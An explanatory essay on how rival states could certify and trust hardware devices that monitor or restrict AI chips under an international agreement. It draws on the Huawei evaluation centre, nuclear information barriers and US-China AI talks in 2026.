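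Baker and colleagues describe how two rival states could both gain confidence in the same hardware. The state that owns the data centre worries that a monitoring device might spy on it or sabotage its work, while the state that relies on the device worries that it might send false reports. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, open design, examine it and perhaps develop it together. The owner could scan the devices, watch their manufacture and limit what they can transmit. The other state could regularly inspect a random sample for tampering.

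The EU already requires two approvals for classified encryption equipment, through its second-party evaluations. With the error rates above, two certifiers would both miss a flaw 1 per cent of the time if their misses were independent, and 5.3 per cent of the time if half of those misses were shared.

Mutual recognition inside each alliance could undo much of this benefit. Suppose two blocs must both approve a device, but each accepts a certificate from any of three national bodies, and each body independently passes a flawed device 10 per cent of the time. A maker that can try all three bodies in a bloc will get a flawed device past that bloc 27 per cent of the time and past both blocs 7 per cent of the time. With a single certifier in each bloc, the device would get past both 1 per cent of the time. Each bloc should therefore appoint one certifier for these devices, or require its certifiers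 to agree.

If two blocs cannot agree on a design, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two processors in each device, one from each bloc. The device would lock down whenever their outputs differed, so a back door in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other. Other countries could trust the device if they trusted the blocs not to collude. Both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure, which might have two layers, one made by each bloc. Aarne and Petrie hope the cost could stay modest, for example rising from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost.

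Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to make the enclosures hard to open. Aarne and Petrie do not think this arrangement would work for the processor, because the bloc that made it could use a hidden flaw to restrict the other's chips.

Joint approval fails when one party benefits from a deadlock. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, each update expires after, say, three months, and a device without a valid update locks down. A state that had secretly found a way to bypass its own devices could refuse to sign the next update, which would disable everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers, perhaps a majority, extend the current version. But if one signature were enough, a state could secretly extend the old version and keep using it in some data centres after everyone had agreed on stricter rules.

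Certificates that expire after five years would create the same opportunity. States could agree in advance that a majority can extend an old certificate while they negotiate. They could also require any state that objects to say what would satisfy it, as the EU does for classified equipment.

The unanimity rule also lets the state most willing to accept risk prevent a new restriction, because all the approvers must agree before it takes effect. If they must all agree before a new device goes into use, the most cautious state can block it, and so can a state that only wants to delay the agreement.

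A state that finds a flaw in installed hardware may be under pressure to keep quiet if replacement is very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This is a strong argument for a separate proof-checking device, which states could replace without discarding the AI chip.

States could also use devices that only report what a chip has done, so that nobody could disable a rival's systems by withholding a signature. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable, because a state that caught its rival cheating could stop complying at once. With devices that can block programs, it would first have to find a way around the devices on its own chips. But reporting devices cannot stop a dangerous program from running, which is the main purpose of a proof-checking device.

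### Separate national regimes

Under separate regimes, a state trusts only the devices that its own experts have examined. It does not have to share its attack methods, and mistakes by other countries' certifiers do not affect it. This can work well for equipment that a state buys for its own use, as with national approval for classified networks.

Separate national authorities would struggle because each state would rely mainly on devices in other countries, which its experts could not check from a laboratory at home. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines how to monitor chips under an agreement, assumes that inspectors have already located most AI chips and that known owners cooperate. A purely national regime could not secure that cooperation.

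*The Closing Window* (2026) describes what states might do if they do not trust the monitoring of chips. They could let each other see everything the chips run, which would expose commercial and military secrets. Or they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, which would mean losing the economic benefits of using the AI systems.

Separate regimes would work much better if rivals agreed to let each other's experts inspect the installed devices. If neither state had to keep its commitments until its own experts were satisfied, this would come close to joint approval without a common office or a shared certificate. It may be easier to negotiate, because the governments would have to agree only on access.

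### The British centre that examined Huawei's equipment

Britain tried a limited version of this with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. In 2010 Huawei agreed to set up a laboratory in Britain (Fortune, 2019). The laboratory, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2019). An oversight board led by British cyber-security officials reported on its work every year.

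The centre held Huawei's source code but at first had trouble showing that it matched the software in British networks. A build is repeatable if anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program. According to Capacity Media, British officials wanted repeatable builds for every Huawei product in the country, so that the centre could routinely compare its own build with the installed software. They also found that Huawei did not properly control security-critical software from other companies.

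The board's 2019 report found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence (Skadden, 2019), but did not attribute them to interference by the Chinese state. The board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks (South China Morning Post). Its next report described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, and the board still had no confidence that Huawei would complete its promised reforms (Converge Digest). The board found progress in 2020 on matching software to source code, but no overall improvement in quality (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2021).

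These reports show that officials can criticise a maker harshly even when the maker owns the laboratory. It probably helped that the officials controlled what the board published. But the large number of ordinary defects made it harder to rule out deliberate ones. A planted weakness could look like another careless programming mistake, which is how Crypto AG's designers wanted theirs to look.

The centre did not settle whether Britain should use the equipment. In July 2020 the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It acted mainly because American sanctions had cut off Huawei's chip supply, which made future products harder to assess.

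Repeatable builds would suit proof-checking devices very well, because each government could compile the published proof checker and compare the result with the program in the device. Chips can't be checked this way, so inspectors would have to scan samples of the hardware. Britain could also remove Huawei's equipment from its own networks, and Huawei wanted to keep selling there. A rival state would lack both advantages.

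### Measuring devices that two sides had to trust

Nuclear arms control is a closer comparison, because both parties are governments and the host has secrets to protect. Inspectors can measure the radiation from a container to confirm that it holds a warhead, but the full measurement could reveal how the warhead works. Britain and Norway began studying this problem in 2007 in the UK-Norway Initiative and developed an information barrier, a closed unit that compares the reading with agreed criteria and shows only whether the object passed. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the state with nuclear weapons, Britain played the state without them, and another radioactive source was used in place of plutonium.

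The host has to be sure the unit does not leak secrets, and the inspectors have to be sure it does not give a false pass. The inspectors cannot take the unit home after the measurement, because it might have stored secret data. One solution is to build several identical units and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which others to take apart.

Suppose the host supplies ten units, the inspectors use one and dismantle three, and dismantling a unit reveals any alteration. A cheating host would do best to alter two of the ten. It would succeed only if the inspectors used one altered unit and did not dismantle the other, which would happen about 13 per cent of the time. The inspectors would dismantle at least one altered unit 53 per cent of the time.

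Britain and Norway are allies, so their work tested the technique more than the politics. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on similar equipment to let the agency check plutonium from dismantled weapons. They developed prototypes but never put the system into use. Rivals can evidently design a measuring device together, but doing so did not give them enough reason to rely on it.

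The IAEA also has to trust equipment that it leaves for months in plants it does not control. It therefore authenticates the data, confirming that they came from the right instrument and that nobody changed them. Its cameras sign their recordings cryptographically and sit in housings that reveal tampering. The agency's traditional metal seals have random scratches inside the cap, which staff photograph before use and compare when an inspector brings the seal back.

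States could use signed data, seals and random selection for proof-checking devices too. Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters", which are close to an information barrier for AI. The relying state supplies and secures the computers that check the other side's declarations, while the inspected state supervises their use and controls what information leaves the building. Each side directly controls what it worries about most, so neither has to accept the other's certificate for it.

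Proof-checking devices would be much harder to trust than nuclear measuring devices. A nuclear information barrier is used to answer one question about one object while both sides watch. There could be millions of proof-checking devices, which might work for years without a foreign official in the room and would need updates as AI changes. Nuclear inspectors can also use slow, simple electronics, but a device that checks traffic to and from an AI chip has to be fast.

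### What the United States and China have agreed since September 2026

At their September summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the talks to produce a way of reporting incidents, but no cooperation on technology. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Such a channel needs no hardware that the other side has to trust.

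The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced AI models before release. Sharing test methods could be a first step towards joint certification, although a method for testing a model does not show whether a chip has a back door. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

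Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that on 20 November Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details.

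Researchers have gone further than the two governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, explores how far the two countries could cooperate on verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing the technology on export controls first. American officials could try out inspections, remote video and location checks on exported chips, and states could later use the same methods to monitor an AI agreement. This would show whether the methods work, but American officials would be checking foreign customers while no foreign government checked American data centres. After the dispute over Nvidia's H20, Chinese officials might also see such checks as another reason to avoid American chips.

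The American and Chinese chip industries are moving apart. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none. Bessent attributed weak Chinese demand for Nvidia's H200 to China's efforts to develop its own chips. If the two governments do negotiate over proof-checking devices, each will probably want them built on chips from its own suppliers and certified by its own experts. Aarne and Petrie's paired processors would suit that situation better than a single approved product, but each country would have to install a processor made by its rival in its most important data centres.
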